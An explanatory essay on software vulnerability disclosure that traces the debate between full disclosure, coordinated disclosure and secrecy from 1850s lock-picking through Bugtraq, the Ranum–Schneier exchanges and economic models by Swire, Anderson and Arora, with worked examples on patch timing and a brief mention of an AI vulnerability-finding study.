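# Full disclosure and security through obscurity: the argument, the evidence, and whether it applies to AI

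## What are the choices when someone finds a security flaw?

Full disclosure is the practice of publishing the technical details of a security flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of a system's design or flaws as a main protection. People who find flaws have argued about these approaches for decades, among themselves and with the companies that have to fix the flaws. A description of a flaw helps the maker fix it and helps users decide what to switch off in the meantime, but attackers can read it too. The argument developed around ordinary software such as operating systems and web servers, and researchers now face a similar decision about weaknesses in AI models.

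A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's security should prevent. The vendor makes the product and can repair it. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Exploitation means actual attacks on real systems. Even specialists can easily confuse the existence of an exploit with exploitation. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), working at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, compiled dates for thousands of vulnerabilities. They found that one of their data feeds had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation. This error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

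### The life of one flaw

Suppose a small company sells a mail server that ten thousand organisations run on their own machines. On 3 March 2021 the company releases version 4, in which a programmer has forgotten to check the length of an attachment's file name. Anyone can now run commands on the server by sending it an attachment with a long enough file name.

Nobody notices the flaw for almost five years. A researcher finds it on 12 January 2026 and reports it privately to the vendor on 14 January, and the vendor confirms it two days later. The vendor has a working fix by 20 March and releases it on 31 March, with a public notice that describes the flaw and gives its CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. On 9 April a stranger who has studied the notice publishes working exploit code. Attacks begin on 13 April. A typical customer installs the fix on 30 April, and some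 never do.

The 76 days between the private report and the notice are called the embargo, when those who know of a vulnerability agree not to publish it. The 30 days the typical customer took to install the fix after its release are called the patch gap. Specialists would call this vulnerability an n-day because the attacks began after publication. If attackers had used it in February, before the public knew about it, it would have been a zero-day.

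Real flaws seldom follow this order. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes an early model of a flaw's life cycle, with seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone automates the attack so that unskilled people can carry it out) and death. Disclosure here means the moment the finder first tells anyone else, which may be the vendor alone. Birth, discovery and disclosure must happen in that order, after which correction, publicity and scripting can happen in any order.

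One of their three cases was phf, a small program that came with two web servers of the 1990s. Jennifer Myers posted the details of a flaw in it to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had issued advisories explaining how to correct it. The first known attack script appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not climb steeply until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998. The figures include only incidents that victims chose to report to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws and break-ins. Arbaugh and his co-authors also picked the three vulnerabilities with the most reported incidents, and a flaw that attackers ignored would have far fewer. Still, the case shows that the patch gap can last long after a correction is available.

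*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came before public disclosure in 268 of the timelines it reconstructed, about 86%, and after it in 19, about 6%. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed packages in Maven, a repository of Java code, and found 106 vulnerabilities that were already in the US National Vulnerability Database while the projects that depended on the code had no fixed release to adopt. In some of those cases, developers had already repaired the source code but had not yet packaged the fix in a release.

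The last step, installation, depends on who runs the software. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* distinguishes software customers install themselves from services the vendor hosts. Customers who install their own copies generally have to hear about a fix before they can apply it. If the mail server in the example had run only on the vendor's machines, the vendor could have applied the fix on 20 March without telling anyone, leaving no patch gap.

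### What each policy changes

The dates above describe coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* treats the process as a negotiation in which the reporter proposes a timeline and the two sides agree on one, sometimes through a third party. Many people call this practice responsible disclosure, but CERT/CC uses that name only for the variant in which the reporter sets the deadline alone. It considers the word "responsible" too vague, because telling the vendor may not be enough to get users a fix.

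The researcher could instead have posted the full details to a mailing list on 12 January, with a proof of concept attached, which is full disclosure. She could also have chosen non-disclosure, which means keeping a vulnerability secret indefinitely. This may suit a vendor who fears bad press or a finder who hopes that no attacker will discover the same flaw. The table shows what might happen to the same vulnerability under each policy.

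| Event | Coordinated disclosure | Full disclosure | Non-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor learns of the flaw | 14 January | 12 January | Only if someone else finds it |
| Public learns of it | 31 March | 12 January | Only if someone else finds it |
| Exploit code becomes public | 9 April | 12 January | Perhaps never |
| First attacks | 13 April | 16 January | Whenever an attacker finds it |
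| Vendor releases a fix | 31 March | 2 February | Perhaps never |
| Typical customer installs it | 30 April | 4 March | Perhaps never |

The middle columns depend on two guesses. The first is that a vendor under public pressure fixes a flaw in 21 days instead of 76, and the second is that attackers start within days once they have working code. The empirical research on disclosure is mainly about whether these effects exist and how large they are.

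The researcher might instead take a middle course, announcing that the flaw exists and explaining how to switch off attachments, but withholding the proof of concept. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* calls this limited disclosure. Limited disclosure is usually meant to slow attackers down until users have a fix. The vendor can also withhold information by making a silent fix, which means repairing the flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. The notes then don't alert attackers to the flaw, although a determined attacker can look for it by comparing the old version with the new. Customers also have no reason to hurry, so they install the fix whenever they next happen to update.

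Official advice now favours coordination. In July 2026, five security bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, including the US agency CISA, published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They ask vendors to agree time frames with researchers (how long these should be is disputed) and to avoid silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements. They also warn against long embargoes, because attackers may find the same vulnerability independently, known as rediscovery, and because an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

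In *Debating Full Disclosure*, a 2007 essay on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that vendors act on private reports only because the reporter could publish instead. If he is right, vendors would be slower to fix flaws reported through coordinated disclosure if nobody ever practised full disclosure.

### Hiding a design and hiding a flaw

"Security through obscurity" covers two practices that need separate arguments. One is hiding how a system works, including its source code, algorithms, and internal layout. The other is hiding a known flaw. The entry *security through obscurity* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, covers both, describing vendors who document "neither any known holes nor the underlying security algorithms". In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (2002), Bellovin and Bush used the phrase mainly in the second sense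 and claimed that hiding vulnerabilities makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited.

The classic authority against obscurity concerns the first practice. In January 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant keeping the material part of the system secret, such as its tables, codebooks and machines, not the key, which is the short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change at will.

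Kerckhoffs wanted a method that French military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, because an army could not expect to keep the method secret. An army that wants every commander to write in cipher has to give the apparatus to many people, and it may lose a copy in any engagement. Such a secret will get out even without treason. Users can memorise a key, however, and replace it after a loss.

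Under this principle, the company should build a mail server that stays secure even when attackers have read all its source code. The forgotten length check means that the server doesn't meet this standard, so the company should fix it. But the principle is a rule for designers, and it doesn't cover whom the researcher should tell in the weeks between discovery and repair. Keeping a flaw secret is separate from keeping a design secret. An open-source project may keep a bug report private for a month, and a company with secret source code may find its flaw described on a public mailing list.

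The principle bears indirectly on known flaws. If a designer should assume that the enemy has the design, a defender should also assume that the enemy can study it and find what the researcher found. Keeping a flaw secret is therefore poor long-term protection. How poor depends on how often and how quickly others rediscover flaws, which no design principle can determine.

Kerckhoffs did publish weaknesses, though his rule did not require it. In the same essay, he promised a new method for breaking the most common ciphers of one important family. He defended himself in advance against the charge of being a bad citizen by arguing that France's enemies could all too easily exploit the situation he was exposing. He also expected officers who had learned to break ciphers to make fewer of the mistakes that reveal a key. Both points reappeared a century later among the arguments for full disclosure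 of software flaws.

### What counts as a better outcome

People who disagree about disclosure are often measuring different things. Even the most obvious measure, time to fix, depends on when counting starts. The Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics, a 2015 framework that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy adapted, measures "time to patch" from the report to the vendor and "total time to patch" from discovery. For the mail server under coordinated disclosure, these are 76 and 78 days. A study that counted from publication would instead record zero days, because the vendor released the fix and the notice together. It would record 21 days under full disclosure, so coordination would look faster even though the vendor took more than three times as long.

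The dates needed to correct this problem are mostly missing. Among 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date public disclosure for 98% and a patch for 15.7%. They found no date for the report to the vendor for any of them. Non-disclosure leaves even less data, because a flaw that everyone keeps quiet about never enters the records.

Time exposed matters more directly to a customer. It runs until the customer installs the fix, and it includes the days under attack, when attackers are using the flaw, which are worth counting separately. In the example, a customer who installs every fix on the day of release spends no days under attack with coordinated disclosure and 17 with full disclosure. For the typical customer, who takes a month, the figures are 17 and 47. So full disclosure makes both customers worse off, even though it cuts the time to fix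 by 55 days.

The result reverses if a criminal group had already found the flaw by itself and had been using it since 1 December 2025. The prompt customer is then open to attack for 120 days under coordinated disclosure and 63 under full disclosure, or 42 if he reads the researcher's post on 12 January and switches off attachments that day. The embargo helps the criminals by keeping the flaw they are using secret. Much of the disagreement about disclosure is about which of these two situations is more common, and the researcher usually cannot tell which one she is in.

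The number of attacks can also be a poor guide to the number of victims. Once most servers have the fix, attackers may send thousands of malicious messages a day and get into hardly any machines, while a spy with a zero-day may make twenty attempts and succeed every time. Attacks are also hard to date. Of the exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a backlog, so they show when the records were entered and are weak evidence of when the attacks began.

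Whether a study reports an improvement can also depend on whether it measures a share or a total. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to a model good at finding vulnerabilities. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. Glasswing changed how many flaws the firms found, and they did not adopt a new disclosure policy, so the result is little evidence about which policy is best. Mosk also notes that a vendor's fix does not show whether users installed it,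 so the study does not measure how long users stayed exposed.

Disclosure's effect on the quality of later software takes the longest to appear. Schneier argued that a vulnerability is largely an externality for the vendor, meaning that the harm falls mostly on users. Publication makes the vendor suffer too, through bad publicity. A vendor who expects such publicity might check file-name lengths more carefully before releasing version 5, in which case full disclosure could harm customers in 2026 but benefit customers in 2030. The dates in the mail server's history would not show this benefit. A study would have to follow whole products for several years to detect it, while their programmers, their tools and attackers' interest in them were also changing.

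## Who argued for publication, who argued for secrecy, and why?

Locksmiths had this dispute long before programmers did. In 1851 A. C. Hobbs, a New York lockmaker, told a group of scientific men at the Great Exhibition in London that English locks were very easy to pick. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he picked a Chubb lock on the door of a Westminster vault in 25 minutes. He then tried a padlock that Bramah, another famous firm, had displayed in its shop window for years with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs needed 51 hours spread over 16 days, and the arbitrators awarded him the money.

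Bramah objected that nobody had watched Hobbs at work, that he had screwed apparatus to the wood around the lock, and that the padlock was forty years old and worse made than its current ones. The Exhibition's jury doubted that picking a lock under such unusual conditions showed it was insecure. Bramah still corrected the defects it had found in the padlock, and Chubb added notches to its locks to block the method Hobbs had used.

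Some people worried that publishing the weaknesses of locks would teach thieves their trade. Hobbs and Dodd gave the classic answer in their 1853 book, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already know more than an author could teach them, so only honest owners learn something. They compared this to a recent exposure of how London milkmen adulterated milk, which told only the customers anything new. The book also explains, with drawings, how to pick a Chubb lock. The picker keeps a steady pull on the bolt, feels for the lever that jams under the strain, lifts it until it comes free, and moves on to the next one that jams.

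The book reprints a good objection to its own argument, from a magazine article of November 1852. According to the article, an encyclopaedia had described the lock-picking method nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people had noticed, which was fortunate for the nation's safes, and Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England with the right tools and skill. Hobbs and Dodd also limited what they would publish. They mention that a dexterous thief with occasional access to one new lock might make a false key for it, but they decline to explain how.

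Everyone involved had a stake in the dispute. Hobbs sold locks that competed with the ones he picked, and he corrected the book sheet by sheet before printing. Chubb had no general objection to exposing weak locks. At an engineers' meeting in 1850, he had presented a lock of the type used at Pentonville Prison, called it worthless, and shown the common burglar's tool that opened it.

### From private reports to public lists

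Computer security began with something closer to secrecy. In November 1988, after a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spread across the early internet, the US defence research agency DARPA set up CERT/CC. CERT/CC took reports of flaws privately and passed them to vendors, whose cooperation it needed. An early staff member later recalled that vendors had threatened more than once to sue if it published. Official notices could be very terse. One from January 1990, cited in flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, named a process-control system but gave no details of its flaw.

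The same post reproduces a December 1994 defence of handling flaws privately. Its writer had found a flaw in software from SCO, a maker of operating systems, and reported it through CERT/CC. He asked people who wanted the details to be patient, because administrators in remote places needed time to hear of the fix and other vendors might be selling code with the same flaw. He also distrusted some of the people asking, who he believed were former criminals posing as researchers.

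People who thought CERT/CC was too slow and too quiet already had an alternative in the Bugtraq mailing list, which Scott Chasin started on 5 November 1993. Its policy was to publish flaws whether or not the vendor had responded, and it carried as many as 776 posts in a month. According to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, some hackers of the period cared only about the craft, while others saw publishing their discoveries as a route to well-paid work. In 2000 Elias Levy, whose company ran a security mailing list, told ZDNet UK (*CERT to disclose software flaws*) that full disclosure had gone from an extreme position to the accepted one in ten years. Posts to Bugtraq stopped in January 2021, and Bugtraq (2026) announced its relaunch this August.

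Vendors complained that finders gave them no warning and broke an unwritten rule. A hacker and consultant who called himself rain forest puppy thought the problem was that nobody had written the rule down. In June 2000 he posted his own version, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, to Bugtraq, and he revised it that October after receiving more than 400 suggestions. The revision, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, gives the vendor five working days to answer a report and then requires updates at least every five working days. The finder may publish if the vendor goes silent, but a vendor that stays in touch can take as long as it reasonably needs to fix the flaw.

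The policy favoured publishing full details when a flaw was made public. Rain Forest Puppy, who wrote it, thought that announcing only a flaw's existence had proved futile, because other people would then look for it and might not follow any policy. He wanted credit from vendors in return, but strongly discouraged payment because it could look like extortion. He told Zetter (2001), in *Three Minutes with Rain Forest Puppy*, that Microsoft supported the policy and was the only vendor he had really heard from. It had once answered one of his reports within minutes, at two in the morning, and produced a fix in two days.

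### Ranum and Culp against full disclosure

Marcus Ranum, who had built one of the first commercial firewalls and ran a company selling intrusion-detection software, argued the opposite at a hackers' conference in July 2000. He said full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", people who attack systems with tools that others have written. The speech was poorly received, and he followed it with a calmer set of slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck*, which analysed the incentives of three groups. Hackers publish to build a reputation, and the worse the flaw, the more attention they get. Vendors want sales and a good image. Users want software that works and does not expose them to attack. The outcome that most rewards the hacker is therefore the worst one for the user.

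Ideally, Ranum wanted vendors to fix a flaw quietly and release the fix only if someone else seemed to have found the flaw. He saw that this gave hackers no reason to take part, so he proposed a neutral body that would start a countdown of perhaps 25 days when it received a report, and keep a public score of how well vendors and hackers behaved. He also wanted software that updated itself, and predicted that this would end the problem within five years.

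Weld Pond, a member of the hacker group L0pht who by then worked for a security consultancy, replied in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* He wrote that vendors knew L0pht would go public, and that Microsoft and Lotus had lately been taking two weeks to fix the flaws he reported. Researchers who never published, he said, got a very different response. This is one man's impression, and vendors might have acted quickly anyway because he was well known. He granted that secrecy would mean fewer script kiddies, but argued that the remaining attackers would be those able to find or buy flaws, and that they could use each one undisturbed for months.

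In *Full Disclosure?*, Heiser (2001) noted that neither man had any economic evidence, and that two other prominent defenders of disclosure were selling a popular book full of exploits. He guessed that total secrecy and total openness were both very costly, and that the best policy lay in between.

Microsoft entered the argument in October 2001, after a year of destructive worms, when Scott Culp, who managed its group for handling reports of flaws, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Culp (2001) named five worms and observed that step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws they used had been widely available beforehand. Some of the worms contained the published exploit code and file names. He argued that researchers could still discuss flaws, but should tell the vendor, wait for the fix, and then describe which products were affected and how users could protect themselves,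 without giving instructions for exploiting them. He warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, vendors would find other ways to protect their customers.

The copied code is good evidence that the worm writers used what researchers had published, but it doesn't show how many worms there would have been without publication. Culp accepted that there would still be some. His critics mostly attacked his employer, Microsoft, instead of raising this problem. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames the Messengers* (2001) drew more than 700 comments. Microsoft did have an obvious interest in limiting publication, since some of the flawed products were its own and publication embarrassed it.

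By the summer of 2002 there was a second public list, Full Disclosure, whose members were soon arguing about a draft standard for "responsible disclosure". Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, told them that the draft owed much to RFPolicy and added duties for vendors as well as researchers. iTnews' *To Hide or Not to Hide?*, a column from about the same time, reported opposition to a plan, backed by large vendors, to keep finders quiet for about a month. Opponents thought that the plan would encourage slow repairs and that attackers would work out the flaws anyway. The columnist suggested limited disclosure at once and the technical details after the fix.

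### The Slammer worm

In July 2002 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in its database software, SQL Server 2000, and warned customers that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on their machines. The Slammer worm arrived in January 2003 and spread through servers whose owners had not installed the fix. Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, wrote that it spread to hundreds of thousands of servers in under 15 minutes, but gave no source for the count.

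Opponents of disclosure used the case to argue that warning people is pointless if they do not act on the warning. The case does weaken the hope that publicity will get users to protect themselves, at least within six months. But it is also a problem for Culp's side, because the worm spread even though the vendor had a fix and had announced it, which is the outcome he wanted from every report. A longer embargo would only have delayed the fix. Total silence might have prevented the worm, but only if nobody else ever found the flaw, and every server would have stayed open to anyone who did.

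Faster installation of patches would have helped, and the two sides had already agreed on this. In 2000, Weld Pond had called for a simple way for users to learn that they were vulnerable and do something about it. Ranum's self-updating software was a more drastic answer to the same problem.

### The 2007 essays and the price of a flaw

In January 2007 the magazine *CSO* published an essay for each position and a third, from Microsoft, in favour of responsible disclosure. Ranum (2007), in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, asked whether ten years of publication had made anyone safer. He wrote that vendors had spent huge sums, yet the rate of new vulnerabilities looked constant to him. He argued that publication had mainly produced free advertising for security companies and a grey market in which researchers sold attacks to the highest bidder.

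Bruce Schneier answered in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, which appears on his blog as *Debating Full Disclosure*. In his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. When researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, vendors called the flaws "theoretical" until somebody attacked. Vendors began to make repairs only when researchers published the full details. Schneier admitted that publication also informs attackers, but thought the benefits usually far outweighed this. He gave no figures to support his history, and Ranum gave none for the constant rate.

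Readers of Schneier on Security criticized both essays. One remarked that Ranum had mostly attacked the motives of people who publish, and that a selfish motive doesn't make publication harmful. Another saw a problem with Schneier's claim that responsible disclosure works only while full disclosure remains a threat. Once responsible disclosure is normal, this reader argued, a judge may treat anyone who departs from it as irresponsible, and the threat would no longer be effective. The reader suggested publishing anonymously.

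Meanwhile, researchers were beginning to want payment for the flaws they found. In 2009 Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov launched the "No More Free Bugs" campaign, saying they would no longer give flaws to vendors for free. Nine years earlier, rain forest puppy had been satisfied with credit. In *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, Schneier explains the shift by researchers' economic incentives. They published flaws when fame was the main reward, then began telling the vendor first when a reputation for good behaviour started to bring in consulting work. But a buyer who wants to use a flaw pays for it to stay secret and unrepaired, so selling to such a buyer leaves users worse off than either earlier practice did.

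Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated disclosure", in 2010 according to flyingpenguin. Many researchers had found the old term hard to accept because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

### Five claims of fact

Much of this quarrel was about fame, money and blame, but it also rested on five claims about how vendors, attackers and users behave. A person could consistently believe any one of these claims without the others.

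1. Vendors ignore private reports unless they expect publication. Besides the accounts of Schneier and Weld Pond, there is a small example from Vidstrom (2002), in *Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*: vendors had refused to look at his findings because he was not a registered customer. Ranum doubted that embarrassment moved vendors much. Vidstrom believed that it did, but worried that a vendor in a hurry might release a fix that failed or broke something else.

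2. Attackers already know about the flaws that researchers find. David Litchfield, a researcher whose company looked for flaws, told Fisher that criminals search too and keep what they find to themselves. Opponents replied that attackers hardly ever bothered with unknown flaws, because so many known ones remained unrepaired. The claim is hard to check from records of attacks. When one of Schneier's readers described a flaw that nobody was using until a researcher published it, another asked how anyone could tell. A careful thief with a secret method robs one bank, and the bank keeps quiet.

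3. Publication arms unskilled attackers. Even some supporters of disclosure conceded this one. Rich Mogull (2006), in *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, wrote that new tools had cut the time from a published flaw to a working exploit from months to hours or days, yet he still wanted the threat of publication to keep vendors honest. Vidstrom thought that script kiddies mattered little because they mostly defaced websites, while the dangerous attackers could write their own exploits. Culp's worms are a serious objection to that. By his account they did billions of dollars of damage, and he thought that the state of affairs let relative novices build such things.

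4. Users can protect themselves if someone tells them about a flaw. Culp answered that they need the fix and not the explanation, as a person can take an aspirin without knowing what causes headaches. Vidstrom had several uses for the explanation. An administrator could look for the same mistake in other systems, or show it to a manager who would not pay for security, and the makers of scanning tools needed it to write their tests. All of these require an administrator with time and skill, and a home user has little use for them.

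5. Publicity improves later software. Developers can study old mistakes, and rain forest puppy thought that vendors could avoid many flaws simply by checking the public record of similar products before a release. Weld Pond agreed that the record was useful but saw programmers repeating the same few errors regardless. Litchfield reported progress in 2003: the easy flaws had gone, and finding a new one was considerably harder than it had been a year before. The critics whom Fisher described thought the supply practically infinite, so that repairing a handful each year would change nothing. Ranum's constant rate does not decide between them, because the number of flaws that people report depends on how many are looking as well as on how many there are.

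## When should secrecy protect users, in theory?

These five claims support different conclusions about whether to publish. If publication both hurries vendors and arms unskilled attackers, deciding whether to publish requires knowing how large each effect is. In the 2000s, a few lawyers, computer scientists and economists built models to work out which effects matter most and when.

### How much each side learns

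In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) began with two contradictory slogans. Computer specialists say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says loose lips sink ships. Swire thought each was right in its own setting, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Rating each effect as low or high gives four cases, which he named as follows.

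| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that published its troop movements would help the enemy and gain almost nothing. Open-source programmers believe the opposite about their code, because attackers would find its weaknesses anyway and publication attracts people who can repair them. A street map is in the public domain and makes little difference to either side. Information sharing is the hard case. A bank that describes a new fraud helps other banks stop it but also helps criminals copy it, so it may prefer to tell only the other banks. Disclosing a software flaw that has no fix also helps both sides, and coordinated disclosure is a similar compromise.

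Swire also wanted to explain why secrecy seems to work worse for computers than for armies. In his earlier paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, he imagined a military base that nobody would expect to reveal where its booby traps are. A hidden trap works well against the first attacker. After that, its value depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can move the trap between attacks.

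Secrecy should protect users less when attackers can make many attempts to uncover the secret. Few soldiers would map a minefield by walking through it, because a wrong step could kill them. But someone attacking a firewall can try thousands of inputs overnight from another country, with little expense or risk, and post the results. Every copy of a mass-market program has the same defenses, so an attacker can buy one and experiment at home. If each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a secret, the secret has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts, but only a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

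Swire gave no such numbers. The security specialist Adam Shostack called the model semi-mathematical for this reason in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on Shostack + Friends Blog. He thought it would be hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Sometimes they learn almost nothing. For example, a suspect who doesn't know that the police are listening to his calls learns nothing by making another one, so the police can keep that method secret for a long time.

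Swire announced the paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list in August 2004, in a post titled *New paper on Security and Obscurity*. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected strongly to its conclusion that computer security and physical security do not differ in any necessary way. He wrote that people know whether someone stole their chair today, but they may not know whether someone broke into their computer. This is a good point, but the model can account for it. A defender who doesn't notice an attack won't move the trap, so the attacker can use the same method again. Undetected attacks therefore make secrecy less useful to the defender.

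A more serious gap for a researcher who has found a new flaw is that the model does not account for time. A flaw that could never stay secret for ten years might easily stay secret for ten weeks, which may be long enough for the vendor to fix it.

### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argued that, under ideal conditions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. He called a system open if its flaws are relatively easy to find, whether because its source code is public or for some other reason.

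His argument is based on the mathematics engineers use to predict how often a tested program will fail. Suppose a program has many bugs, and testers hit bug *i* at random at a rate of E_i per hour. The chance that bug *i* is still there after t hours of testing is e^(−E_i·t). The program's failure rate at that point is the sum of E_i·e^(−E_i·t) over all its bugs.

Testers soon find the bugs that cause frequent failures, and bugs that very rarely cause failures add little to the program's total failure rate. After t hours of testing, most of the remaining failures therefore come from bugs that take roughly t hours to appear. Over a wide range of t, the total failure rate is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code, so ten times as much testing makes the program fail about a tenth as often.

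Now suppose the company hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If only attackers had this difficulty, their success rate would fall to K/(λt). But if the testers have to work without the source code too, t hours of their work remove only as many bugs as t/λ hours did before. More bugs are left, each one is harder to find, and the two effects cancel:

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

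If λ is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing without the source find only as much as 2,000 hours with it. The program is left with five times as much exploitable weakness, but attackers take five times as long to find any given part of it.

Anderson compared this with the economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, a seller earns the same average revenue from any well-behaved type of auction. Governments still raised very different amounts from their mobile-phone spectrum auctions because the conditions were not ideal. The theorem is useful because auction designers can use it to identify which conditions to examine. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, his 2005 version of the argument, Anderson said he had not shown that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice.

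The result holds only if there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, and the vendor fixes them at once. The last condition removes most of the disclosure problem. If vendors fixed every flaw on the day someone found it, and users installed the fix that day, there would be no embargo to argue about and no patch gap. Anderson knew this was far from reality, and he noted that IBM had fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. He thought such delays might be the main factor in network security, since most attacks used published flaws that already had a fix.

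Bugs are not always independent either. Banks used specialised processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers, and for about twenty years few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors' obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity may well have protected the banks for those twenty years, but it also let them come to depend on a design with many related weaknesses.

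Attackers also benefit from needing only one bug. Imagine a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is one in a thousand. Eric Rescorla concluded that finding and disclosing such flaws might do more harm than good, since repairing them barely slows attackers down.

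The theorem also fits poorly with the one comparison Anderson offered. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so it should have had far more testing and far fewer remaining flaws, yet each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He guessed that Linux had better code initially or users who were better at reporting problems. Counts of reported flaws are a weak measure of security, so this comparison can't settle whether the theorem holds in practice.

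### One flaw, secret or published

The delays that Anderson's theorem leaves out can decide whether secrecy protects users. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a payroll program. If she tells only the vendor and never publishes, the vendor fixes it in 90 days. If she publishes everything at once, the vendor fixes it in 60 days, but attacks begin immediately. In either case, every customer installs the fix the day it is released.

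Publication therefore means 60 days under attack. Secrecy means anything from 0 to 90, depending on when attackers find the flaw by themselves. Suppose that they find it at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that they have it by day x is then 1 − e^(−rx), and adding up this chance over all 90 days gives the expected number of days under attack:

90 − (1 − e^(−90r))/r

If attackers would need a year on average, this comes to about 10 days, and secrecy is much better. If they would need 90 days, it comes to 33. The two policies are equally good when attackers need about 32 days on average (r ≈ 0.031), and publication is better only if they need less time.

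This calculation assumes that a day of secret attacks does as much harm as a day of public ones. It may do less, because a few attackers who want to keep their method may use it sparingly. If secret attacks do a tenth of the daily harm, then 90 days of secrecy harms customers at most as much as 9 days of public attacks, even if attackers knew of the flaw from the beginning. Publication exposes them to 60 days of public attacks. So for this flaw alone, secrecy does less harm than publication, however quickly attackers find the flaw. The same holds whenever secret attacks do less than two thirds of the daily harm of public ones, because two thirds of 90 is 60.

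The case for publication is stronger when customers can protect themselves. Suppose half of them switch off the vulnerable feature as soon as they read the researcher's post. Publication then does as much harm as leaving every customer exposed for 30 days, instead of 60. If secret and public attacks are equally harmful to an unprotected customer, the two policies now do the same harm when attackers need 103 days on average to find the flaw, so publication is the better policy in many more cases.

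### Why vendors are slow and how a deadline helps

The vendor in the example takes 90 days when it could take 60. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) attributes this kind of delay to losses the vendor doesn't bear. The vendor pays for the fix, and a quick fix costs more than a slow one. Attacks harm its customers, and the vendor bears only part of their losses, for example through lost sales.

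Suppose that each day of attacks on the payroll flaw costs customers €10,000, and that fixing it by day n costs the vendor €9 million divided by n, so a fix in 30 days costs €300,000 and a fix in 60 days costs €150,000. If the researcher publishes at once and the vendor has to cover all of its customers' losses, the vendor does best to finish in 30 days. If it has to cover only a quarter of the losses, it does best to finish in 60 days, which is twice as long as would be best for the vendor and its customers together.

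While the flaw stays secret, the vendor has even less reason to hurry, because there may be no attacks. If attackers need 150 days on average to find the flaw, the vendor's cheapest choice is to finish the patch around day 90.

In the model of Arora and his colleagues, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC sets a protected period and publishes the vulnerability when it ends, whether or not there is a fix. The vendor knows the date and decides when to release its fix. The table shows what the vendor would do under four policies, again if attackers need 150 days on average and secret attacks are as harmful as public ones.

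| Policy | Fix released | Expected days under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 60 | 60 |
| Publish on day 30 | Day 60 | 33 |
| Publish on day 60 | Day 60 | 11 |
| Never publish | Day 90 | 22 |

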